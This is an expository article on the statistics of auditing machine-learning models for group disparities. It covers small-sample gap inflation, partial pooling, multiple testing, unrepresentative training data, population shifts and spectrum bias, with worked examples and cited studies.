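
Many reports summarise a long list of groups by the gap between the best and worst results. Chance inflates this gap, because random error is likely to have made the best result look better, and the worst look worse, than the system's true performance for those groups.

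If the model finds exactly 85% of ill people in each of the 40 combinations, all the true gaps are zero. But if the test includes only three ill people per combination, the largest measured gap will be at least 67 points in about 92% of such tests and 100 points in about 13%. A gap between two groups chosen in advance, such as B's gap from A, does not have this upward bias, because the groups were not chosen based on their test results.

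In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarising differences among many groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst and the variance. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands merely because the language groups are smaller.

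For the variance, the size of the error is known exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

The standard error measures how much chance moves a group's result from sample to sample. In the example with 40 identical combinations, each squared standard error is 0.85 × 0.15 / 3, or 0.0425, so the measured sensitivities would have a standard deviation of about 21 points even though the true ones are the same. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the second term, which removes the error on average.

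They then bootstrapped an interval around the corrected variance, but the problem came back because the original sample already contains chance variation, and redrawing samples from it adds a second layer of about the same size. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers. They compared the methods on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance.

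| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change a conclusion. On the Adult census records, the ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in sensitivity between races and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

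Lum and colleagues' correction solves only part of the problem because it applies to the variance, not the largest gap, and the variance doesn't identify the worst-off group. The correction also needs a reasonable estimate of each group's standard error, which data from three patients can hardly provide.

### Borrowing information from other groups

If a group has only three ill people, results from similar groups may say something about it. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, or partial pooling. In its simplest form, it pulls each group's result towards the overall average:

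estimate = average + w × (group's own result − average)

w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here t² is the variance of the true rates across groups and s² is the squared standard error of the group's own result. A small group has a large s², so its own result gets little weight.

Suppose the average sensitivity across subgroups is 85%, the true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model detects one of the three ill people in one subgroup. The weight on that subgroup's observed rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0425), or 0.19, so its estimated sensitivity is 75% instead of 33%. If the model had detected 10 of 30, the weight would be 0.70 and the estimate 49%.

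Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, pulls a group towards others that share its characteristics. It describes each group's rate as a sum:

rate = baseline + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of ethnicity + effect of this particular combination

The sum can also include benign explanations, such as the number of earlier hospital visits. A penalty on the size of the effects shrinks most of them towards zero unless the data support them. The method returns each group's own result when there is no penalty and gives every group the same estimate when the penalty is very heavy. Herlihy and colleagues choose a penalty between these extremes by checking how well the method predicts held-out data.

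They tested it by repeatedly drawing 5,000 records from about 74,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients and comparing the estimates with the rates in the full data. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, although two older shrinkage methods did about as well. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. This improvement is useful but modest. A 20% reduction would narrow a 26-point interval, like the one for B, to about 21 points.

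In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) use a similar sum but estimate from the data how much each kind of effect varies. Their method can also use results from other organisations that test the same model, and those organisations need to share only summary figures for each group. In one experiment, they trained an income model on Californian census data and evaluated it in 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, using results from other states typically halved the error of the separate estimates, and it increased the error in only two of the 50.

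Both methods treat the variance of a single observation as roughly the same in every group, and SureMap also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. The more important assumption is that a group resembles others that share its sex, age or ethnicity. Most of SureMap's advantage came from the overall average and these single-characteristic effects. If a model fails on one small intersectional group in a way that the group's separate characteristics don't predict, partial pooling will make that failure look milder. Finding such failures is a main reason for testing intersectional groups. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards showing less disparity and advise users to look at the intervals as well as the estimates.

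Those intervals can also miss the true value more often than they should. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which concerns educational tests, simulated a standard partial-pooling model and found that its 95% intervals covered the true value only 72% of the time in one condition. The alternative it proposes gives up some precision for more reliable coverage. Medical statisticians face the same trade-off in clinical trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance for trials has also proposed borrowing information across subgroups.

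An analyst can reasonably report both the raw and pooled figures, since the largest raw gap tends to be too big and the largest pooled gap may be too small.

### Testing many groups at once

Running more significance tests produces more false alarms. If an analyst tests 40 groups at the 5% level and the model treats them all alike, two will look significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%.

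The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of the 40 groups falls to 0.125%. Several recent audit methods instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The analyst first calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no true gap. The analyst then ranks the 40 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/40, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The procedure flags the group with the last p-value below its limit and every group ranked before it.

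Either correction makes real gaps harder to detect. The gap between A and B has a p-value of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the test. That is significant for a single comparison, but if the gap were one of 40 comparisons, it would remain significant after correction only if many of the other p-values were also small. Analysts can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which groups matter most.

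Auditors can also run a more useful test, checking whether each gap exceeds a tolerated amount instead of whether it differs from zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines tests of this kind with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The choice of test also affects statistical power. *FairTree* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 500 people, one test still had high power when the smaller group made up 20% of the sample, while another had low power at every group size.

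### "No significant gap" does not mean "no gap"

If the model had detected 31 of the 40 ill people in group B, the gap between the groups would not have been statistically significant. Many readers would take a report of "no significant gap" to mean that the model works equally well for both groups, although the data would have been compatible with a gap of 28 points.

Roy and colleagues give three explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in each case. In their simulated data, covering 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, the size of a gap correlated only moderately (0.56) with how often it reached significance. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could detect raised the correlation to 0.78. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation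 in the false negative rate across groups, but the intervals were so wide that they called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of equality.

A fixed threshold can flag gaps that are not statistically significant and miss gaps that are. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data at random 20 times and applied a common rule that flags any gap in selection rates above 10 percentage points. The rule flagged one small group in about half of the splits, though that group's gap was never statistically significant. In the Adult data, a large group had a significant gap that fell below the threshold.

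*Significant excess*, a measure from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), is meant to reflect both the size of a gap and how certain it is. It counts only the part of the gap that chance cannot readily explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. With Newcombe's interval, B's 15-point gap would score about 1 point, or zero if the model had found one more patient.

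*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also uses this idea in training, so that gaps with weak statistical support have little effect on the model. On a German credit dataset with 500 training records and 32 groups, a version that responded to every measured gap had a prediction error about as high as that of a model giving everyone a 50% chance. But the paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can score zero, in which case the method does little to reduce it.

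Whether a model passes a fairness test can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist's test, which presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist's test, which presumes the reverse. Suppose the service requires a sensitivity of at least 80% in each group. By their one-sided limits, B's true sensitivity could plausibly be as high as 86% or as low as 64%. Because 80% lies between these limits, B passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. If the model had found 300 of 400 ill people instead of 30 of 40, B would fail both.

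An organisation can pass the optimist's test by collecting little data, whereas the pessimist's test gives it a reason to collect more. But a good model may fail the pessimist's test for years because a group is small. Himmelreich and colleagues also criticise a third approach, which multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit is 1 percentage point, a model could pass even if all its predictions were wrong for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population.

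The data support a claim that two groups are treated alike only if the whole interval for the gap falls within a margin that someone has judged harmless. Suppose the service chose a margin of 5 points and the model truly found 85% of ill people in both groups. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, the test would need about 390 ill people from each group, and B has only 400.

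## What unrepresentative training data do to a model

Unrepresentative training data can make a model worse for a group, even if the test data are representative. Suppose the health service trains its model on records in which B makes up 5% of patients instead of 20%, then tests it on a random sample of all its patients. The model may miss more ill people in B than it would have with representative training data. But apart from sampling error, the test measures the model's sensitivity for B correctly, because the sample represents the people who will use the service.

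### Why average error favours the larger group

A model usually learns by adjusting its predictions until the average error over the training records is as small as possible. With two groups, this average is

average error = s × error in B + (1 − s) × error in A

where s is B's share of the records. The smaller the share, the less a mistake in B counts.

Whether this harms B depends on the link between the features and the outcome. Take a much simpler model that knows only whether a patient has a raised level of some substance in the blood. Among people with a raised level, 30% are ill in A and 60% are ill in B. If the model minimises the average squared error, it gives all of them the same estimated risk:

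estimated risk = s × 60% + (1 − s) × 30%

Here s is B's share of the training records with a raised level.

| B's share | Estimated risk | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 15 points too high | 15 points too low |
| 20% | 36% | 6 points too high | 24 points too low |
| 5% | 31.5% | 1.5 points too high | 28.5 points too low |

If the service scans everyone with an estimated risk above 35%, cutting B's share of the training data from 20% to 5% means nobody with a raised level gets a scan, including people in B whose true risk is 60%.

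Now suppose that, in both groups, 30% of people with a raised level are ill. The estimate is then 30% whatever B's share of the data. What the model learns from A also holds for B, so a shortage of records from B does little harm if the whole dataset is large enough.

A model that is given each person's group can estimate the two risks separately. B's share of the training data then matters less than the number of people from B. With 1,000 people from B who have a raised level, the estimate of their risk would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, but with ten it would be off by about 15.

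Even then, the model may not use the information. Many learning methods penalise complexity, so they distinguish between groups only if doing so reduces the average error enough. In this example, the reduction in squared error is

s × (1 − s) × (0.6 − 0.3)²

This is 0.0225 when B supplies half of the records and 0.0043 when it supplies 5%. The groups differ by the same amount in both cases, but the difference has about a fifth as much effect on the average when B supplies 5%.

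### How often a group's share matters

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed up to 100% of a historically disadvantaged group from the training data and left the test data intact. The table shows how many percentage points lower sensitivity was for that group than for the advantaged group. The predicted outcome is usually favourable, such as a high income or not reoffending.

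| Data and groups | Nobody removed | 80% removed | Everyone removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census records, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| Adult census records, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| US employment records, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| German credit records, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 |
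| Skin images, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Removing 80% of the group changed the gap by 3 points at most. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasize underrepresentation in training data, although they urge developers not to use this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Some of the comparisons are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect. On the crime data, for example, the gap had a standard deviation of 11 to 14 points across repeated runs.

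Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, suggest why a group's share of the training data matters only in some cases. They trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then retrained its last layer on datasets of equal size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. When the groups were red and green digits, the share had almost no effect on accuracy. When the groups were low and high digits, a group's accuracy dropped sharply as its share fell. A model that can recognise a red 2 can also recognise a green 2, but not necessarily an 8.

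Their explanation concerns the list of numbers into which a neural network converts each image before making a decision. If these numbers look alike in two groups among cases with the same true outcome, the groups' shares should matter little. Alloula and colleagues proved this for the case in which only the last layer changes:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The term ε measures how far apart the two groups are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, the group's accuracy can change by at most 5 points.

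The theorem sets only an upper limit, so a large ε does not prove that a group's share of the training data matters. But in experiments on real data, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its retraining data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source. In tests of two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of procedure or X-ray view raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

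Alloula and colleagues also found that extra data did not reliably help most when a group had been scarce in the original training data or when the model had worked badly for it. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which tests models that describe chest X-rays, likewise finds that results were almost always best for Black patients, although the dataset had more than twice as many white patients.

### Small training sets and existing disparities

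The effect of scarcity can also depend on how unequal the outcomes already are. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, define two effects of training data on a gap:

sample size bias = gap after training on a small sample − gap after training on unlimited data

underrepresentation bias = gap after training on a skewed mix of groups − gap after training on the population's mix

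In practice, the largest available training set stands in for unlimited data. The experiments covered three standard datasets (Adult, COMPAS and a Dutch census), six metrics and five types of model, including logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The tests for sample size bias used 30 models trained at each size, from 10 to 2,000 records for COMPAS. The tests for underrepresentation bias kept the training set at a fixed size, such as 1,000 records, and varied the mix of groups, sometimes until one group supplied less than 1% of the records.

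Zhioua and colleagues also made versions of the data with different amounts of inequality. In the most extreme version of Adult, 90% of men and 10% of women had a high income. Small training sets shifted the gap by as much as 38 points in data this unequal, and by almost nothing when the rate was 50% for both groups. Models trained on less data usually had smaller gaps, which the researchers traced to the models relying less on sex when samples were small.

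A very skewed mix of groups also reduced the gap when the data were highly unequal, but widened it when men and women had similar outcomes to begin with.

Zhioua and colleagues describe the smaller gaps as underestimates of discrimination, which could be misleading. They tested the models on population-sized test sets, so a model with a small measured gap did treat the groups more alike. The gap is an underestimate only in the sense that training on more data would produce a larger one. A developer could therefore see little disparity in a pilot study and a large disparity in the finished product. A small gap is also not a good sign if the model has learned too little to be useful.

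The gaps in overall error rate and in area under the curve (AUC) were steadier than the other metrics. The overall error rate counts false positives and false negatives together. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Zhioua and colleagues suggest that a small training set often contains mostly one outcome, which can improve one side of a model's performance at the expense of the other. Metrics that combine both sides change less.

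They recommend such metrics when training data are scarce, but a steady metric can miss the harm that matters. In the worked example, the overall error rate is 10% in A and 13% in B, a gap of 3 points, while the gap in sensitivity is 15 points. The overall gap is smaller because most of the people counted in the overall rate are healthy.

### Why random undersampling can have no effect

Simulations reprinted in Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), seem to point to the opposite conclusion. Baumann generated 100,000 artificial people in two equal groups. Their outcomes depended on random noise and two features, which could stand for salary and neighbourhood. Group membership affected neither the features nor the outcome. A model trained on these data had an accuracy of 86%, a sensitivity of 82% and a false positive rate of 11% in both groups.

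Baumann then removed members of one group at random until it was at most 1% of the size of the other. This did not affect accuracy or any of the fairness metrics, except when almost nobody from the group was left.

Two differences probably explain most of the conflict with Zhioua and colleagues' results. First, their largest effects came from data in which sex almost determined the outcome, whereas group membership was irrelevant in Baumann's data. In the blood test example, this is like both groups having the same risk at the same test level, so changing their shares does not change the estimate. Second, the sample sizes differ, and 1% is 500 people in a group of 50,000 but only ten in a training set of 1,000 records. In real census data, features may also relate to income differently for men and women, even after researchers equalise the share with high incomes. That could explain why extreme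 scarcity widened the gap in Zhioua and colleagues' more equal data.

The result also depends on random removal. When Baumann kept mainly those members of one group who had low values on the salary-like feature, large gaps appeared in selection rates and sensitivity. The link between features and outcome was still the same for everyone, so these gaps probably reflect who was left in the data more than any damage to the model.

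### Adding people from the scarce group

Collecting more data from a scarce group can widen the gap between groups. Zhioua and colleagues started with 100 men and two women from the Dutch census, then added women at random until there were 100 of each. The gap widened on every metric except AUC. It also widened when they started with 100 women and added men.

This is probably because a more even mix makes a difference between groups easier to learn. The factor s × (1 − s) from the blood test example is 13 times as large with 100 women and 100 men as with two women and 100 men. If women in the data have worse outcomes, the model then learns to predict worse outcomes for women.

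Adding only women with favourable outcomes narrowed the gap. But this makes the training data less like the population, and is hard to defend unless the recorded outcomes are unfair. If the health service added only ill people from B, its model would tend to overestimate the risk for healthy people in B. Zhioua and colleagues accept that ordinary data collection helps when group membership is relevant to the task, as in face recognition or detecting a rare disease. Their warning is about decisions such as loans and college admissions, where they think group membership should not matter.

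They also tested reweighing, which gives scarce groups more weight during training. It kept the gap close to zero even when one group was extremely scarce, but worked poorly when the whole training set was small. A second method, which builds a fairness constraint into training, widened the gap under extreme scarcity.

More data can also do harm if the added outcomes are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, then compared training with and without that group. The gap was wider with the group included in six of the eight comparisons. Only one of these differences, 13 points for marital status in the Adult data, clearly exceeded the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving a group out.

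*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a related experiment on medical images, in which 25% of one group's positive cases were mislabelled as negative. Accuracy fell significantly only where a model could easily tell the groups apart, and it fell most for the mislabelled group.

Ceccon and colleagues recommend prioritizing testing over training when allocating scarce, high-quality records. This fits their finding that training on such records often makes little difference to a model, whereas testing on a small group can require every true case available.

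### Face analysis since *Gender Shades*

The best-known example of models failing an underrepresented group comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Training data dominated by lighter-skinned faces is a plausible cause, and many people attributed the difference to it, but the study did not establish this because it did not vary the programs' training data.

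Face recognition is a different task, in which a program checks whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups, and that the size of the difference depended on the algorithm, the application and the data.

In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a table updated in March 2025 shows that the rate of false matches, in which an algorithm mistakes two people for one, still varies by age, sex and race. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similarity between faces and notes that they occur even in pristine images, so better cameras alone would not remove the problem.

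Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites a NIST report in which a threshold that gave one false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 gave about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a rate roughly 700 times as high. Verihubs blames training data made up mostly of white faces, but the comparison, like *Gender Shades*, does not isolate the cause.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms that estimate age from a face. Slides by Grother on NIST's tests show that one developer's face recognition algorithms became much more accurate overall between 2017 and 2026, but this result does not measure gaps between groups. Grother also warns about the continued use of old algorithms, which may still make errors that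 newer versions avoid.

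## How population differences and selective sampling mislead a bias metric

A gap between groups can appear in representative data even when no model could do better. Selective sampling can also hide a large gap. An analyst who looks only at the bias metric may therefore blame a sound model or approve a harmful one.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues start with the best possible model, which predicts each person's true risk given the information it uses. A group-blind version uses only people's features, such as age and test results, while a group-aware version also uses their group. Neither version has errors from small samples or poor fitting, so any gap must come from differences between the groups themselves.

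Covariate shift means that the groups have different features, but people with the same features face the same risk. For example, *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) cites age as a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. If one group is older than another, and the risk at each age is the same in both, the older group will have more cases purely because of its age.

Outcome shift occurs when the same features carry different risks in different groups. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues, 2021) used the health records of 1.47 million adults in England. After adjustment for age and sex, South Asian people with a body mass index (BMI) of 23.9 developed type 2 diabetes at the same rate as White people with a BMI of 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The equivalent BMI for Black people was 28.1.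 A model that used BMI but not ethnicity would underestimate the risk for South Asian people.

Label shift means that a condition is more common in one group than in another but looks the same in both. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which a larger share of men than women have a disease.

Presentation shift means that prevalence is the same, but the condition looks different. Jones and colleagues describe patients who are referred for ultrasound scans later in a disease in some places than in others, so the disease looks more advanced on scans from the places with late referral.

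Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once. In the English records, for instance, average BMI also differed slightly between ethnic groups.

The table shows what the best possible model is guaranteed to equalise across groups. The "meaning of a score" is equal if people with the same score are equally likely to be ill, whichever group they belong to. "Error rates" are equal if every group has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate at every threshold.

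| Difference between groups | Best group-blind model | Best group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Meaning of a score | Meaning of a score |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Meaning of a score |
| Label shift | Error rates | Meaning of a score |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Meaning of a score |

Including each person's group as an input to a model doesn't improve its predictions under covariate shift, because the other features already contain everything relevant to risk. Under the other three shifts, including it improves predictions but can also widen a gap between groups.

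Suppose a blood marker is raised in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, and that prevalence is 10% in A and 20% in B, as in the worked example. A group-blind model that flags everyone with a raised marker has a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. But a raised marker means a 47% risk of illness in A and a 67% risk in B, because illness is more common in B. A group-aware model estimates these risks separately. If the health service uses that model and scans everyone whose risk is above 50%, it scans people with a raised marker only in B, so sensitivity is 0% in A and 80% in B. The gap in sensitivity has grown from zero to 80 percentage points, even though the risk estimates have improved.

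Leaving out the group label does not always make a model group-blind. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, classifiers predicted patients' sex almost perfectly from chest X-rays (AUC of at least 0.98) but much less well from photographs of the retina (0.64). When features reveal the group as clearly as the X-rays did, a model without the label can behave much like one that has it.

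### Comparing a group with a matched population

Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation" to check whether a population difference explains a gap. The analyst picks something to control for, which can be the features, the true outcome or the model's score. The next step is to reweight the whole population until it resembles one group in that respect, and then to calculate

unexplained difference = metric in the group − metric in the reweighted population

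Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone like them belongs to the group. If the weighted result is close to zero, the characteristic explains why the group's result differs from the population's.

The calibrated model discussed earlier as an argument against parity has only two scores. It gives 1,400 patients a risk of 55%, and 770 of them are ill. It gives the other 8,600 a risk of 5%, and 430 of them are ill. The service scans only the higher-risk patients, so sensitivity is 55% in A, 82.5% in B and 64% overall.

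To make the population resemble A, the analyst weights the higher-risk patients by 800/1,400, since 800 of them belong to A, and the lower-risk patients by 7,200/8,600. The weighted numbers of ill people are then

flagged: 770 × 800/1,400 = 440

not flagged: 430 × 7,200/8,600 = 360

The reweighted sensitivity is 440/800, or 55%, the same as A's. Repeating the calculation for B gives 82.5%. The groups' different mixes of risk therefore explain the whole 27.5-point gap.

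In the original model, however, prevalence alone does not explain group B's low sensitivity. The model's sensitivity is 90% for group A and 75% for group B. Because B has twice the prevalence of A, the analyst might control for the true outcome. But this gives every ill person the same weight, so the population's sensitivity stays at 85%, still 10 points above B's.

Positive predictive value is more revealing here. It was 50% in A and 65% in B, and it was unclear which group this difference favoured. In a population reweighted to B's prevalence, the value would be 68%. B's figure, though higher than A's, is therefore 3 points lower than expected at its prevalence.

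### Simulations, census records and X-rays

Pfohl and colleagues simulated each kind of shift with two groups and one feature, using 50,000 records for training and 20,000 for testing. For group-blind models, controlling for the feature explained differences in average prediction error only under covariate shift, or when the feature almost completely separated the groups. Controlling for the outcome explained these differences only under label shift, and only for group-blind models. Controlling for the score explained them wherever a score meant the same in both groups.

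Giving the model each person's group improved its predictions in the situations where the theory implied it should. Sensitivity did not always rise too, because sensitivity and the number of false positives often rose or fell together. Someone who tracked only sensitivity could have mistaken the better model for the worse one.

The researchers then used records for people in California from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. One task was to predict whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people in the data. The other was to predict whether a low-income person under 65 had public health insurance. The share who did ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

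In the income model, features such as education, occupation and hours worked explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly. In the insurance model, the features did not generally explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. The performance gaps in the two models should therefore be interpreted differently, even though both models were built from the same survey. Because the true causes are unknown, the experiment can show which explanations fit the data but cannot confirm any of them.

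Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast within a single model in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They tested models on two large American datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and resampled the test data so that racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. One task was to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding, where a false positive means the model wrongly calls an abnormal X-ray clear. Another was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

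| Result | Dataset | White patients, original | Black patients, original | White patients, resampled | Black patients, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Sensitivity, pleural effusion | CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Sensitivity, pleural effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

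Age and prevalence seem to account for nearly all of the gap in "no finding", but for none of the gap in pleural effusion. When Glocker and colleagues tested each model on the other dataset, the original gaps stayed about the same, although the two training sets had quite different patients. They took this as a sign that the make-up of the test data explained the gaps. That is plausible for "no finding", but the remaining gap for pleural effusion could come from something the resampling did not match, such as how much fluid patients had, or from the models or the recorded diagnoses.

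Even the differences that disappeared could matter to patients, because in the original data a Black patient with an abnormal X-ray was more likely to get a false all-clear, whatever the statistical reason.

### A bad model can pass

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a controlled evaluation can mislead when a model fits the data badly. For example, a version of the two-score model that scans everyone at 5% risk and nobody at 55% would be useless. Its sensitivity is 45% in A and 17.5% in B. If the analyst controls for risk, the sensitivities in the reweighted population are exactly the same as these, so the unexplained difference is zero in both groups. This result correctly shows that the model treats people with the same risk alike, even though it treats them all badly.

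A subtler case is more likely in practice. If B has few training records, the model may predict poorly for the kinds of patient common in B, and equally poorly for the few such patients in A. Controlling for features would then attribute B's low sensitivity to its unusual mix of patients, even though more data or a more flexible model might improve the sensitivity.

Controlling for the score has the same weakness as calibration. The bank described earlier, which judged applicants by neighbourhood and ignored their income, could pass this check too. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using controlled evaluations alongside ordinary results for each group, and choosing what to control for based on knowledge of how the data were generated.

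A gap that can be explained may still be unfair. Jones and colleagues give the example of a set of skin images in which disease prevalence differs by race because some patients have less access to skin clinics. They contrast this with the link between age and Alzheimer's disease, which will persist wherever doctors use the model. Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased setting and ask whether the link between group and disease would still exist there. That requires medical knowledge and a moral judgement about what counts as unbiased.

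### How selective records hide a gap

So far, the records have matched the target population. An earlier example split the 400 ill people in B by distance from the hospital. Suppose instead that detection depends on severity, with the same numbers. The model finds 180 of the 200 severe cases but only 120 of the 200 mild ones.

Now suppose the test data come from hospital records. The records include everyone in A and every healthy person and severe case in B, but they miss many people in B with mild disease, who never see a doctor. The measured gap depends on how many people in B with mild disease do see one.

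| Mild cases in B that enter the records | Ill people recorded in B | Found by the model | Measured sensitivity in B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 300 | 75% | 15 points |
| Half | 300 | 240 | 80% | 10 points |
| A quarter | 250 | 210 | 84% | 6 points |
| None | 200 | 180 | 90% | 0 points |

In every row, the model misses 100 ill people in B when the service uses it on the whole population. If no mild case enters the records, the test counts only 20 of those 100.

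The other metrics give little sign of the problem. With no mild cases, B has a recorded prevalence of 11%, a positive predictive value of 53% and a selection rate of 19%, compared with 10%, 50% and 18% for A, so the two groups look almost identical. A controlled evaluation of the same records would also show hardly any difference.

Selection can also exaggerate a gap. If the records included every mild case but only a quarter of the severe ones, perhaps because severe cases went to a different hospital, measured sensitivity in B would be 66% and the gap would be 24 points.

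Medical researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. They call it spectrum bias, though Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) prefer "spectrum effect" in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases range from barely present to obvious, and tests make most of their mistakes near the borderline. A sample with many advanced cases has fewer people near the borderline, so the test looks more accurate. For example, a pregnancy test would seem more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where more of the pregnant women would be in the first weeks.

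In an invented example, Usher-Smith and colleagues compare two studies of a test for bacterial infection. In the first, the infected patients come from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and the uninfected ones from its orthopaedic clinic, and the test's sensitivity is 97%. In the second, on the general population, it is 72%. Selective sampling can inflate the reported performance of AI in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that developers' datasets may contain too many X-rays with obvious disease.

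The spectrum effect also makes pure label shift less common than it may seem. Under label shift, ill people look the same in both groups, even if one group has more of them. But prevalence and severity often vary together. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found a significant link between prevalence and a test's sensitivity or false positive rate.

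A bias metric can mislead when the mix of mild and advanced cases differs between groups. If people in one group reach a doctor later, their recorded cases will be more advanced and easier to detect. Poor access to care would then raise the model's measured sensitivity for that group and make the model look fairer.

### Evidence from American health records

Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied who is missing from medical records. They used data from 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research programme that links patients' survey answers to their electronic health records. More than half of the participants had delayed care or struggled to pay for it in the previous year, and those people were more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

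The researchers counted conditions that participants reported but that were missing from their records. For 29 of 37 conditions, this happened significantly more often among people who had delayed care or struggled to pay for it. Records lacked 47% of this group's reported cases of high blood pressure, compared with 41% for other participants. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

The differences were consistent but not large. Across all conditions, poor access lowered the chance that a reported condition appeared in the record by about 1 percentage point, or 2 points when the researchers looked only at the past year. Gaps in the records were common for everybody. Self-reports can also be wrong, and the participants were not a representative sample of Americans.

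Zink and colleagues also trained a model to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes. It detected 66% of the cases among people with good access, 58% among people who struggled to pay and 57% among people who had delayed care. Only diagnoses in the records counted as cases, which left out people whose diabetes no doctor had noticed. If their diabetes was harder to predict, the true gap would be wider than the measured 9 points, but nobody can tell from these data whether it was.

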